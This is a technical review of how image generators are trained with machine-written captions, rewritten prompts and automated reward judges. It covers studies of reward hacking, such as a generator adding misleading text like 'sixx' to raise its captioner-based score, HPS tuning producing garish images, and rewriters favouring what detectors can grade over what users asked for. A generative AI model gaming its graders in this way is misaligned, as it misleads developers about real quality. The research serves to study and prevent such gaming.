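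| Test | All web captions | All machine-written captions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score, human-written COCO captions | 28.9 | 29.2 | 0.3 |
| CLIP score, COCO captions rewritten by the same captioner | 29.3 | 32.5 | 3.2 |
| Score from a CLIP trained on the new captions, same rewritten captions | 19.9 | 28.3 | 8.4 |

The gain grows as the test depends more on the captioner. In the last row, the captioner wrote both the training captions and the test prompts, and the judge was trained partly on its captions. A generator could score well on such a test by learning the captioner's phrasing, including its mistakes. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones, worsened from 32.5 to 37.6 on the human-written captions but improved from 36.2 to 27.8 on the rewritten ones.

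The improvement is at least partly real, though. GPT-4V, which had no part in writing the captions, also rated the pictures for the rewritten captions higher, at 2.53 out of 5 compared with 1.40. The generator had evidently learned to follow long descriptions in this captioner's style, but the team didn't test it on long descriptions written by people. Keeping a few web captions in the training data helped with ordinary prompts. The best CLIP score on those prompts, 29.9, came from a mixture with 15% web captions.

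### Is it better for a caption to be accurate or detailed?

A longer caption gives the captioner more chances to be wrong. Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024), in *Precision or Recall?*, tested this trade-off between detail and accuracy using about 8,000 images, each with a human-written general caption and descriptions of particular regions. They had a language model add a few errors to some sentences while keeping them mostly right. They then trained the generator PixArt-α on captions with different amounts of detail and different shares of altered sentences, and graded it on T2I-CompBench.

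| Training captions | Average score | Position score |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences altered, no extra detail | 0.238 | 0.088 |
| All sentences altered, three extra descriptions | 0.300 | 0.173 |
| All sentences accurate, no extra detail | 0.320 | 0.151 |
| All sentences accurate, three extra descriptions | 0.347 | 0.199 |

On average, generators trained on short accurate captions scored higher than those trained on flawed captions almost three times as long. Cheng and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than detail, but the long flawed captions led to better position scores. A likely reason is that the short captions seldom described where things were, so even a partly wrong description gave the generator something to learn from.

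The pattern was similar with real captioners. BLIP's captions mentioned about two things each and were 93% accurate, while uform's mentioned more than six and were 83% accurate. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored slightly higher after training on BLIP's captions than on uform's (0.377 against 0.371). LLaVA's captions, which mentioned about five things and were 91% accurate, gave the best result, 0.384. But the team also used LLaVA to grade the accuracy of all three sets, and acknowledges that this may have biased the grades towards LLaVA's own captions.

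### Long captions and short prompts

The most thorough recent test comes from Princeton's i1 project, published in June 2026. Zeng and colleagues had five vision-language models caption the same 13.7 million images and trained a generator on each set of captions. The choice of captioner strongly affected how well the generators followed prompts. The captioners that led to better generators also tended to write longer captions, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of caption quality from that of caption length.

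The team then varied the share of long captions in training and tested each generator on GenEval, whose prompts are only a few words long. They tried the original prompts, the same prompts repeated several times, and versions that a language model had expanded into a paragraph.

| Long captions in training | Original prompts | Repeated 12 times | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
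| 20% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

The generator trained only on long captions scored 0.17 on the original prompts. Repeating each prompt 12 times raised the score to 0.49, even though repetition adds no information. So the generator could already draw many of these scenes, and much of its trouble came from prompts that were shorter than anything it had trained on. Rewriting the prompts raised the score to 0.73, higher than the generator trained on short captions scored with any version of the prompts.

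Zeng and colleagues conclude that developers should train only on long captions and rewrite short prompts, but their results also support training on a mixture. A generator trained with 60% long captions matched the long-only generator's 0.73 on rewritten prompts and scored more than twice as high on the original ones. The difference hardly matters for a service that rewrites every prompt, but the mixture looks like the better choice for people who run a downloaded model without a rewriter, at least for prompts like GenEval's.

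Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, found other drawbacks of long captions. They trained an early version of Stable Diffusion on a million images, changing only the captions, and tested each resulting model on more than 1,000 scenes described at four lengths. Captions from stronger models improved prompt following, but dense captions made the pictures less attractive. With short prompts, the pictures also became bland and alike, even though the training used no reward. Captions of random lengths avoided most of the trade-off. The researchers link the trade-off between attractiveness and prompt following to the model's limited capacity, so it may be weaker in today's larger generators.

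### The captioner's mistakes become the generator's

Nobody tells a generator what "left" means. It learns the meaning from the pictures whose captions contain the word, which makes the captioner part of the specification. In the ideal case, a generator trained on machine-written captions learns the distribution

$$p(x \mid c) \propto p_{\mathrm{data}}(x)\; q(c \mid x)$$

where $p_{\mathrm{data}}(x)$ is how common image $x$ is in the training data and $q(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the captioner writes caption $c$ for it.

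Suppose half the dogs in the training photographs are on the left, and the captioner gets the side right 80% of the time. Then 80% of the pictures captioned "a dog on the left" show the dog on the left. A generator that learns this data perfectly will put the dog on the left 80% of the time when given that prompt. If the captioner picks the side at random, the generator will be right half the time, however long it trains.

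Betker and colleagues report that DALL-E 3 was unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of" and "behind", and they blame their captioner, which was unreliable about where objects are. Given a botanical drawing of a flower, the captioner would also often make up a genus and species, even when the correct name was written in the picture. DALL-E 3 was in turn unreliable with prompts such as "Arum dioscoridis", the name of a plant. Betker and colleagues didn't run an experiment to confirm either cause. Web captions rarely give positions, so DALL-E 3 might have had trouble with "left" even without machine-written captions. Its trouble with plant names is harder to explain without the captioner.

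Segalis and colleagues' captioner made the same kind of mistake when it described a Ducati motorcycle as "a green benelli motorcycle", although the alt text had given the right make. A captioner can also lose a name by replacing it with a general description. In Recap-DataComp-1B, the web caption "Western Kingbird" became a description of a small grey and yellow bird. The new caption is accurate, but a generator trained on it alone won't learn which bird to draw when a user types "Western Kingbird".

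Web text is still useful, even though much of it is poor. When a web caption fits its image only moderately well, *Nucleus-Image* gives both to a captioner, which writes an improved version. It treats the web text as context rather than fact. It also reserves its more accurate captioners for material where invented details are more likely, such as diagrams and scientific figures.

A captioner can influence what an image generator produces even when every caption is true. Brack and colleagues kept the training images the same, varied the wording of the captions, and generated 100 pictures for each of 150 occupations. The wording strongly influenced the balance of men and women in the pictures.

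### A frog, a raccoon and a pair of jeans

OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 on long captions, so it had GPT-4 expand users' short prompts before generation. This can help with difficult prompts such as "a bird scaring a scarecrow", which reverses the usual roles. GPT-4's version described a large bird swooping down and a scarecrow that seems to tremble. The longer prompts raised DALL-E 3's DrawBench score from 70.4% to 81.0%. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion XL gained only about three and four points, respectively, as one would expect if training on long captions makes a generator more dependent on long prompts.

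GPT-4 also added details that nobody had requested, and its instructions encouraged this. The instructions described users as people who want "detailed, amazing images" and gave worked examples. In one, the user types "draw a frog playing dominoes". The sample answer describes a frog in a jacket and jeans, playing against an elderly raccoon. The frog sits on a worn table with a green cloth on it, in a forest with a large tree in the background.

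Some added detail is unavoidable, since a picture of a frog playing dominoes has to show some kind of place, but it doesn't have to include a raccoon. A user who pictured the frog playing alone gets a different scene, and may never see the text that added the raccoon.

Rewriting can also make images easier to grade instead of closer to what the user wanted. The instructions for i1's final rewriter list "Object Detectability" as a goal and require clear gaps between objects so that detectors can separate them. One of Zeng and colleagues' examples turns "a small lion and a big horse" into a "miniature lion figurine" beside a realistic horse. Another replaces Dumbo with a small grey elephant with massive ears. Both pictures would probably pass a detector's check, but they would not satisfy a user who wanted a lion cub or the Disney character.

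Other developers have set stricter rules. The general instructions in *Lens* allow visual details that make a scene concrete but forbid new important objects, which would rule out the raccoon. They also require already detailed prompts to stay almost unchanged. *Boogu-Image-0.1* proposes that a rewriter should never do worse than leaving the prompt alone. Developers can test this by generating pictures from the original and rewritten prompts and asking people which better fits the original request.

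A rewriter may even "correct" something the user intended. In *Maestro* (2025), a system that revises prompts over several rounds, a language model sometimes treated fantastical requests as illogical and changed them. Each round builds on the last, so small changes can add up. The system therefore ends each round by checking the new prompt against the user's original prompt.

### Which prompt should the grader use?

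The frog prompt has two requirements, that there is a frog and that it is playing dominoes. The rewritten version has about ten, counting the raccoon, its age, the worn table, the cloth, the jacket, the jeans, the forest and the tree. A picture that gets everything right except that the frog watches while the raccoon plays meets about 90% of the rewritten prompt's requirements, but only one of the user's two. A picture of a bare frog playing dominoes alone on a white background meets both of the user's requirements but fails most of the rewritten ones.

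The original prompt is the right standard for judging a complete service, because it is the only text that came from the user. The rewritten prompt helps find the source of an error. If a raccoon the user didn't ask for appears in both the rewritten prompt and the picture, the rewriter added it and the generator followed its prompt.

Betker and colleagues had GPT-V grade the DrawBench pictures against the original prompts, even when the generators had received longer ones. In their human test of prompt following, however, raters saw the full rewritten caption. DALL-E 3's large lead in that test therefore shows how well it followed GPT-4's descriptions, which isn't quite the same as how well it followed people's original requests.

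Even grading against the original prompt can miss unwanted additions. GPT-V was told to ignore objects that the prompt didn't mention. Similarly, the rubric in *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (2025) counts it as drift when a rewritten prompt removes or contradicts something the user specified, but not when it adds a compatible detail. The frog's jeans would not count as drift by that standard. To catch such additions, evaluators would have to ask people separately whether the picture contains anything they didn't want, and the answers will depend on how much the prompt leaves open.

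### When generators train on rewritten prompts

A rewriter's additions affect one picture at a time unless developers also use the rewritten prompts for training. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of training. A vision-language model acting as a critic checks a generated picture, finds an error and writes a more explicit prompt. The generator then learns to respond to the original prompt as it would to the critic's version.

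In one example, the prompt is "four brown monkeys" and the picture shows three. The critic rewrote the prompt to request four again, but also put the monkeys on a mossy log in golden sunset light. In 59% to 74% of its revisions, the critic added a setting or lighting that nobody had requested. To see what happens to such additions, the researchers instructed a critic to add warm sunset light to every revision. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium originally drew sunsets in 2.2% of test pictures. After five rounds of training, it drew them in more than 80%, but its prompt following had hardly improved.

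The reason is that the original prompt already contains the correct number. The critic's version differs from it mainly in the log and the light, so these make up most of what the generator learns. The researchers' remedy is to write the critic's prompt twice, once with the correct number and once with the error. If $r$ is the version with four monkeys, $\tilde r$ the same text with three, and $c$ the user's prompt, the generator's new target direction is

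$$v^\star = v(c) + \lambda\, w(\sigma)\,\big[v(r) - v(\tilde r)\big]$$

where $\lambda$ and $w(\sigma)$ set the strength of the correction at each noise level $\sigma$. The log and the sunset appear in both versions and largely cancel out, which leaves the difference between three monkeys and four.

With this method, sunsets stayed below 4%. The geometric-mean score on GenEval 2 rose by about 11 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and for Qwen-Image-2512, but by only 1.9 for a small version of FLUX.2. The critic and the main judge are both Qwen3-VL models, so the researchers also used a judge from another model family.

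### How this differs from tuning on a reward

Black and colleagues used a captioner to score the generator's own pictures, and the generator could raise its score by adding misleading text, such as "sixx" above eight turtles. Recaptioning uses the same kind of model earlier, on pictures that already exist. The generator can't change those pictures to get a different caption, so it has no score to raise this way.

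The two methods' formulas have the same form. Recaptioning multiplies how common a picture is by $q(c \mid x)$, and reward tuning multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The methods can give the same result when the judge outputs only yes or no. If that judge makes the same mistakes as the captioner in the dog example, and tuning starts from the distribution of the same photographs, a generator tuned until every picture gets a "yes" will also put the dog on the left 80% of the time.

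Reward tuning and training on machine-written captions differ when scores are graded and pictures are strange. As the KL penalty weakens, reward tuning can spread a rare flaw to most of the pictures. In caption training, the captioner fixes $q(c \mid x)$, the probability of caption $c$ given picture $x$, in advance, and longer training doesn't make it more extreme. A captioner that errs in 20% of cases passes on errors at about that rate.

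The pressure can return in two ways. Developers may choose the captioner and rewriter that give the best benchmark results, as the i1 team did when it compared captioners, and so favour whatever the benchmark's grader scores highly. When training is repeated, each round can also reinforce the one before. When the critic's prompts, which favoured sunsets, guided a generator through a copy of itself that the researchers updated every round, one of the older methods reached 98% sunsets in two rounds.

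Recaptioning can also teach a generator scenes that it almost never draws, which a reward can't do well. If the generator gets a scene right once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of GRPO groups of eight images will contain a correct picture. If better captions raise its success rate to one in ten, 57% of groups will contain one. Reward tuning can then reinforce the correct pictures, provided that the judge can recognise them.

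## Can several judges, or better ones, close the gap?

Every judge described so far overlooks something. Developers have tried combining several judges, so that one might catch what another misses. They have also tried building better ones.

### One generator, four rewards

Hong and colleagues tested combined judges in January 2026. They used reinforcement learning to tune Janus-Pro, an open model that both interprets and generates images, on four rewards: HPS, a preference score; the score of an object detector, Grounding DINO; the score of ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt; and a combination of HPS and the detector. The team tracked eight scores over about 3,000 training steps.

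Training on a single reward mostly improved the scores closest to it. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the detector and ORM scores, and the run began to collapse soon after step 1,200. When the reward was the detector or ORM, the trained score climbed steadily, while HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA's rating of visual quality fell. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward showed no consistent rise in any run.

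Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, while training on the detector or ORM produced plain scenes built around a few objects, with less variety and realism. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains, but training still favoured HPS and the colours remained oversaturated. All four runs also produced malformed objects and bodies, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

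### Why the combination helped only in part

Hong and colleagues scored their 202 pairs of clean and broken images with a range of judges to find out why no reward prevented the broken objects. The table shows each judge's accuracy, which is how often it gave the clean image the higher score, with ties counted as half.

| Judge | Clean higher | Tie | Broken higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
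| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

These judges have similar accuracies but different weaknesses. HPS performs close to chance and the aesthetic score does worse, while the detector ranks the clean image higher in 46 of the 59 pairs it can distinguish.

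This helps explain why adding the detector to HPS wasn't enough. Suppose the generator draws one intact handbag and one mangled one, and the detector finds a handbag in both. The detector gives both pictures the same score, so HPS alone determines which one training reinforces. The detector can still correct HPS when an object is missing, which is probably where most of the improvement came from.

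### A judge made from 200 examples

Hong and colleagues then built ArtifactReward, a judge that checks only for visible defects. They collected about 200 generated images, some clean and some broken, and used an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without changing its weights. They improved only the question it answers.

The question began as a single line asking whether the image had unrealistic artifacts. In each round, a program picked out images that the current wording got wrong, had a language model diagnose the mistakes and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that best fitted the labels. One resulting version lists irregular lighting, odd object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic or surreal effects. With $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ for the probabilities of the two answers, the reward is

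$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

ArtifactReward's accuracy of 0.80 is the highest in the table, but Hong and colleagues don't say whether they kept the 202 test pairs separate from the examples that shaped the question, so the figure may be too high.

They also added ArtifactReward to each training run and tested the resulting models on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that depend on general knowledge. For example, "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" calls for mooncakes. GPT-4o grades the pictures for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. The table covers the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro.

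| Reward | Consistency (1B) | Realism (1B) | Aesthetics (1B) | Consistency (7B) | Realism (7B) | Aesthetics (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| HPS + detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
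| HPS + detector + ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.577 | 0.521 | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Adding ArtifactReward to HPS sharply raised realism but lowered the aesthetic score, from 0.612 to 0.547 on the small model. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour. When they added ArtifactReward to the detector alone, the aesthetic score rose, so the drop occurs where HPS had already pushed that score up.

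The same table contains evidence against the paper's main claim. On the small model, training on HPS alone beat the untuned model on consistency, realism and aesthetics. If GPT-4o's grades reflect what people want, that run doesn't meet the formal definition of reward hacking, despite its garish colours. The large model fits the claim better, because HPS training lowered its consistency and realism while raising its aesthetics. Perhaps the small model had more room to improve before HPS's errors began to matter.

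Combined rewards also look better on WISE than in the training curves. HPS with the detector scored higher than either reward alone on both consistency and realism, at both model sizes. HPS alone did less well on a third benchmark, EvalAlign, where the faithfulness score fell slightly after HPS training on both models, from 0.764 to 0.757 on the small one, and rose to 0.930 when ArtifactReward was included.

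### One reward against four

Ping and colleagues measured what a generator loses when preference scores are added to a reward for prompt following. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, once on the GenEval 2 score alone and once on four equally weighted rewards: GenEval 2, CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2. The last two columns of the table use prompts from PickScore's dataset, which was not used in training.

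| Reward used in training | GenEval 2 | PickScore, GenEval 2 prompts | PickScore, other prompts | HPSv2, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 21.00 | 19.99 | 0.210 |
| GenEval 2 alone | 56.6 | 21.21 | 19.33 | 0.206 |
| All four | 39.9 | 25.09 | 22.07 | 0.349 |

Adding the other rewards lowered the GenEval 2 score by 16.7 points. Scores fell by between 17 and 38 points with every training method the team tried in both settings, on this generator and on a 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 model.

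The choice of judges probably made the loss larger. PickScore and HPSv2 are adapted from CLIP, as *Follow-Your-Preference++* notes, so three of the four equally weighted rewards come from one family. Suppose a picture with the right number of giraffes gets an advantage of 1 from GenEval 2 but −0.5 from each of the other three. Its average advantage is −0.125, so training makes the model less likely to produce similar pictures.

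However, some of the loss on GenEval 2 may not be real. The team's best single-reward run on FLUX.2 reached 92.6, about twice the 44.6 of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Its training prompts followed the benchmark's template and its reward was the benchmark's score, so some of those points may come from pictures that suit the grader. If so, the preference scores might have prevented some reward hacking as well as some real progress.

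After training on GenEval 2 alone, the model's PickScore on the other prompts was 0.66 lower than the untuned model's. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that, with a gap of this size, people would choose the untuned model's picture 66% of the time. The four-reward run scored much higher on those prompts, but it had trained on PickScore and HPSv2. Its high scores on new prompts show that the changes carry over to other subjects, but they don't show that people like the changes.

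Ping and colleagues' own method, Flow-DPPO, makes the compromise less costly. The ratio that Flow-GRPO clips, between a denoising decision's new and old probabilities, is a noisy guide to how far the generator has moved. Each step draws from a Gaussian distribution, so the distance between the old and new versions has an exact formula:

$$D = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{old}} - \mu_{\text{new}} \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

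Here $\mu$ is the centre of the Gaussian and $\sigma$ its width. The logarithm of the ratio varies randomly around $-D$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2D}$. Even at $D = 0.02$, the ratio would fall outside the common limits of 0.8 and 1.2 by chance in about 31% of decisions. Flow-DPPO uses $D$ instead of the ratio, and blocks an update only when $D$ exceeds a threshold and the update appears to push the generator further away.

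With all four rewards, this raised the GenEval 2 score from 39.9 to 48.1 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 46.8 to 57.7 on FLUX.2. PickScore also rose slightly. The rewards still conflicted, since Flow-DPPO scored 78.9 and 85.1 on the same generators when it trained on GenEval 2 alone.

### Averaging models instead of scores

A weighted sum forces developers to choose the weights before training. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed training a separate copy of the model on each reward and averaging the finished networks:

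$$\theta = \lambda\, \theta_1 + (1 - \lambda)\, \theta_2$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights of the two tuned networks, and $\lambda$ can take any value from 0 to 1. Averaging the weights tends to work because both networks start from the same pre-trained model and stay fairly close to it, whereas averaging unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. Developers, or even users, can adjust $\lambda$ without more training.

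The image experiment used a diffusion model with 2.2 billion parameters and two aesthetic judges, one trained on rated photographs and the other on a mix of real-life and manga images. The averaged models achieved better combinations of the two scores than a model trained on both rewards together. Mixing 10% or 20% of the model tuned for the manga judge into the one tuned for the photograph judge even raised the photograph judge's score.

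Both judges measured beauty, so the experiment doesn't show that averaging can reconcile beauty with prompt following. Rame and colleagues also acknowledge that training can exploit errors in the rewards. If two judges both overrate mangled hands, both copies may learn to draw them, and so may the averaged model.

### Pareto methods

Other researchers avoid fixed weights by looking for pictures that offer a good compromise. One picture dominates another if it scores at least as well with every judge and better with at least one. Suppose two judges, one for text accuracy and one for beauty, give four pictures the scores (3, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3) and (1, 1). Each of the first three dominates the last, but none of them dominates another, so those three form the Pareto front.

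*POCA* (2026), a method for generating images that contain text, ranks the images in each GRPO group by Pareto dominance. It trains on the images that no other image dominates and on those at the bottom of the ranking, and gives the rest an advantage of zero. An image with legible text but poor looks can therefore stay in training without anyone having to set relative weights for legibility and appearance.

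Ba and colleagues, whose CLIP-only run showed HPS falling as CLIP rose, build a separate Pareto front for each prompt. Before training, they generate 50 pictures per prompt and score them with four judges. They then train the generator to move its weaker pictures towards the front. The targets are scores the original generator has already reached on that prompt, so this stage puts less pressure on the generator to keep raising a score.

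Of the four judges, CLIP predicted 60.3% of human choices, HPS 72.9%, ICT 87.6% and HP 88.5%. The ICT figure may be flattering because ICT comes from the team's own 2025 work, and the test data included a set that the same team had ranked partly by rule. During training, GPT-4o periodically checked the pictures for early signs of collapse. It agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases. When it found signs of collapse, the program removed the judge responsible and returned to an earlier checkpoint. Training then continued with ICT and HP, and the generator could search for better scores than those on the original front.

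The table shows how often pictures from the tuned generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, beat the original's on each score and on all four at once.

| Training | ICT | HP | CLIP | HPS | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS alone | 50.1% | 41.7% | 37.1% | 88.3% | 8.0% |
| HP alone | 52.5% | 90.3% | 44.3% | 57.3% | 13.7% |
| Equal-weight sum | 51.1% | 52.1% | 47.4% | 83.0% | 12.7% |
| Equal-weight average of four models | 50.6% | 54.2% | 42.2% | 81.9% | 11.2% |
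| Pareto method | 56.4% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 61.7% | 17.1% |

Weighting the scores equally didn't improve them equally. Both the sum and the averaged model raised HPS in more than 80% of pictures but left the other scores about the same or lower. Hong and colleagues saw the same bias towards HPS when they combined it with a detector. The Pareto method favours HP instead, and its pictures scored lower on CLIP than the original model's more often than they scored higher.

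If each score rose or fell at random and independently, about 6% of pictures would improve on all four scores. The Pareto method's 17.1% is well above that, but training on HP alone reached 13.7%, slightly more than training on the equal-weight sum of all four judges' scores.

### How preference training can weaken a judge

If one good judge can match four mixed ones, building better judges looks promising, but training on more human votes isn't a reliable way to build them. HPSv3 started from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and learned from more than a million comparisons. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* compared HPSv3 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B by giving each model an image with one correct and one incorrect caption.

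| Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | Before preference training | After (HPSv3) |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | 56.6% | 66.8% |
| Same words in a different order (Winoground) | 83.4% | 66.9% |
| Positions (WhatsUp) | 97.0% | 85.9% |
| Counting (CVBench) | 70.5% | 62.7% |

HPSv3 became better at predicting votes and worse at recognising whether a caption is true. The study tried to prevent this loss in a smaller model. Changing fewer weights helped only slightly. Averaging the tuned judge with its original version, as *Rewarded soups* does with generators, didn't restore its visual skills. Training the model's probability of answering "Yes", instead of adding a new scoring layer, kept most of those skills but made its preference predictions about two percentage points less accurate.

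Changing the data worked better. An ordinary training pair has one prompt and two images, so the judge can often predict the vote from looks alone. The study added CrossPairs, which have one image and two captions. Write the score as $r(x,c) = a(x) + m(x,c)$, where $a$ depends only on the image $x$ and $m$ on how well it matches caption $c$. For two captions of the same image,

$$r(x, c_1) - r(x, c_2) = m(x, c_1) - m(x, c_2)$$

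When the judge compares two captions for the same picture, the picture's beauty doesn't favor either one. To learn that "four giraffes" is right and "five giraffes" is wrong, the judge has to use the number. Kim and colleagues' TextNorm makes a similar comparison after training, whereas CrossPairs build that comparison into the judge.

The final mixture had 119,765 ordinary pairs from ImageReward's data and 37,444 CrossPairs, which came from existing collections of captions and questions about images. The new judge predicted 66.3% of human preferences, about as many as HPSv3, and did much better on the visual tests. When it chose the best of 50 pictures by the generator FLUX.1-schnell, the GenEval score was 78.1%, against 75.7% for the next-best judge. It also outperformed the other judges throughout a short reinforcement-learning run on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. These gains are modest,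 but GenEval's detector is a fairly independent check because the judge wasn't trained with it.

In the same experiments, a generator tuned on HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on a black background when prompted for a flat vector logo on a white one. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) gives a similar example, in which HPSv3 rewards an appealing image that breaks the prompt's specific requirements. To address this, it scores images against explicit written rules, so that visual appeal can't so easily make up for a missing object.

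### Judges that write a checklist

In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) train a judge to write its own rules for each picture. Their Thinking Reward Model (TRM) receives the prompt and the image and lists what to check under prompt alignment, visual quality and aesthetics. For a picture of four giraffes by a lake, the list might include the number of giraffes and whether their legs are intact. The model answers each item yes or no, summarises the answers and gives a score. Because it sees the image before writing the list, it can check for faults that the prompt gives no reason to expect.

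TRM learned this format from about 20,000 examples of image generation and 28,000 of image editing. A larger model wrote the checklists and scores, and human experts reviewed them. Bai and colleagues then trained TRM on about 4,000 pairs of better and worse pictures. The usual Bradley–Terry approach rewards a wider gap between two scores even when their order is already right, so the scores drifted towards the extremes. The team instead gave full credit once the gap passed a set margin. If the worse picture averages 0.60 and the margin is 0.05, scores of 0.66 and 0.95 for the better picture earn the same credit.

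| Judge | GenAI-Bench | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 67.9% | 59.8% |
| HPSv3 | 70.8% | 60.2% |
| TRM's base model, same scoring format | 58.9% | 59.4% |
| TRM after learning from examples | 70.1% | 65.8% |
| TRM after learning from pairs | 71.2% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.1% | 74.4% |

TRM barely beats HPSv3 on one test of agreement with human preferences and clearly beats it on the other, where TRM is still wrong about a third of the time. The figures exclude pairs that a judge scored equally. TRM and HPSv3 also differ in their base models and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checklist.

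TRM also works as a training reward. Training with it raised FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.73 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's from 0.66 to 0.72. Training directly on GenEval's detector had raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score to 0.95, but the smaller gain with TRM is better evidence of real improvement because the model wasn't trained on the detector used to score it. However, the benchmarks in this experiment mainly measure prompt following, so they could miss a loss of variety or a new glossy style.

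Other results also favour judges that reason. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* reports that writing out the reasoning steps makes a judge's scores more reliable, and the resulting judge accounted for most of the improvement in *Pref-GRPO*. But a judge can write a perfect checklist and still miscount the objects in an image, so an ordinary program may need to do the counting, as in *GenOlympiad*.

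Reasoning judges also limit the choice of training method. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) points out that gradients can't easily pass through written text. Developers can use such a judge with GRPO, which needs only a score, but not readily with methods such as DRaFT.

### Who checks the checkers?

A held-out score can reveal reward hacking only if its judge makes different mistakes from the training judge. The table shows what some widely used judges have in common.

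| Judge | Built on | Learned from |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP | Ratings of single images |
| PickScore | CLIP | Pick-a-Pic votes |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | HPD v2 rankings |
| ImageReward | BLIP | ImageReward rankings |
| Judge trained with CrossPairs | Qwen3 | ImageReward rankings and paired captions |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL | A newer, larger set of comparisons |
| ArtifactReward | Qwen2.5-VL | About 200 labelled images |
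| TRM | Qwen3.5 | Checklists, scores and picture pairs |
| GenEval 2's grader | Qwen3-VL | No extra preference training |

The last five judges are all derived from the Qwen family, so moving away from CLIP has partly replaced one shared base with another. They are different models with different training, but their errors may still be related.

A little statistics shows why this matters. If $K$ judges make errors of equal variance $s^2$, and each pair of judges has an error correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

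$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

Averaging the scores of four judges with unrelated errors reduces the error variance to a quarter of $s^2$. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 85% of $s^2$. Training makes this worse because it favours pictures that several judges overrate.

In Hong and colleagues' HPS run, for example, the aesthetic score rose along with HPS even though it wasn't part of the reward, while the detector's and ORM's scores fell. Anyone who checked only the aesthetic score would have approved the run. However, a shared CLIP base doesn't guarantee that scores will agree, since PickScore, another CLIP model, showed no consistent rise.

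*Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (2025) trained on CLIP's score and used PickScore as one of its checks. It also measured variety by the distance between CLIP vectors, so differences between images that barely change those vectors would hardly count. The researchers recognised the risk and added a check based on BLIP.

Shared data can cause the same problem as a shared base model. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) evaluates images with PickScore, HPSv3 and ImageReward instead of CLIPScore and aesthetic predictors, because the first three measure preference more directly. But PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic's votes, so it is a weak independent check on a generator trained on the same votes.

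*Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) separates the training and test judges more cleanly. It trains on a program that reads the lettering in a picture, and tests the result with GenEval's detector, HPSv3 and UnifiedReward. A generator that covers its pictures in huge, legible letters could exploit the reading program without scoring well on the other tests.

### What human evaluation adds

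People can notice faults that no judge was designed to detect, and they can tell whether a higher score makes a visible difference. In *GDRO*, higher text scores mostly made no visible difference. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Ping and colleagues had people rate their tuned generators, so it is uncertain whether people would find ArtifactReward's pictures more realistic, or how many of the pictures behind the GenEval 2 score of 92.6 are correct.

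Human studies vary widely in strength. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* sensibly asked about text accuracy and visual quality separately, but the only annotator was one of its authors.

In a test by Ba and colleagues with 300 prompts, ten annotators preferred the Pareto method's pictures to the original generator's in 76% of comparisons. PickScore, which wasn't used in the training, had risen by only 0.07, a gap that predicts a preference of about 52%. The annotators evidently saw a difference that was barely reflected in PickScore. The study reports a single win rate for prompt fidelity and visual appeal together, so it doesn't show which of the two they were responding to.

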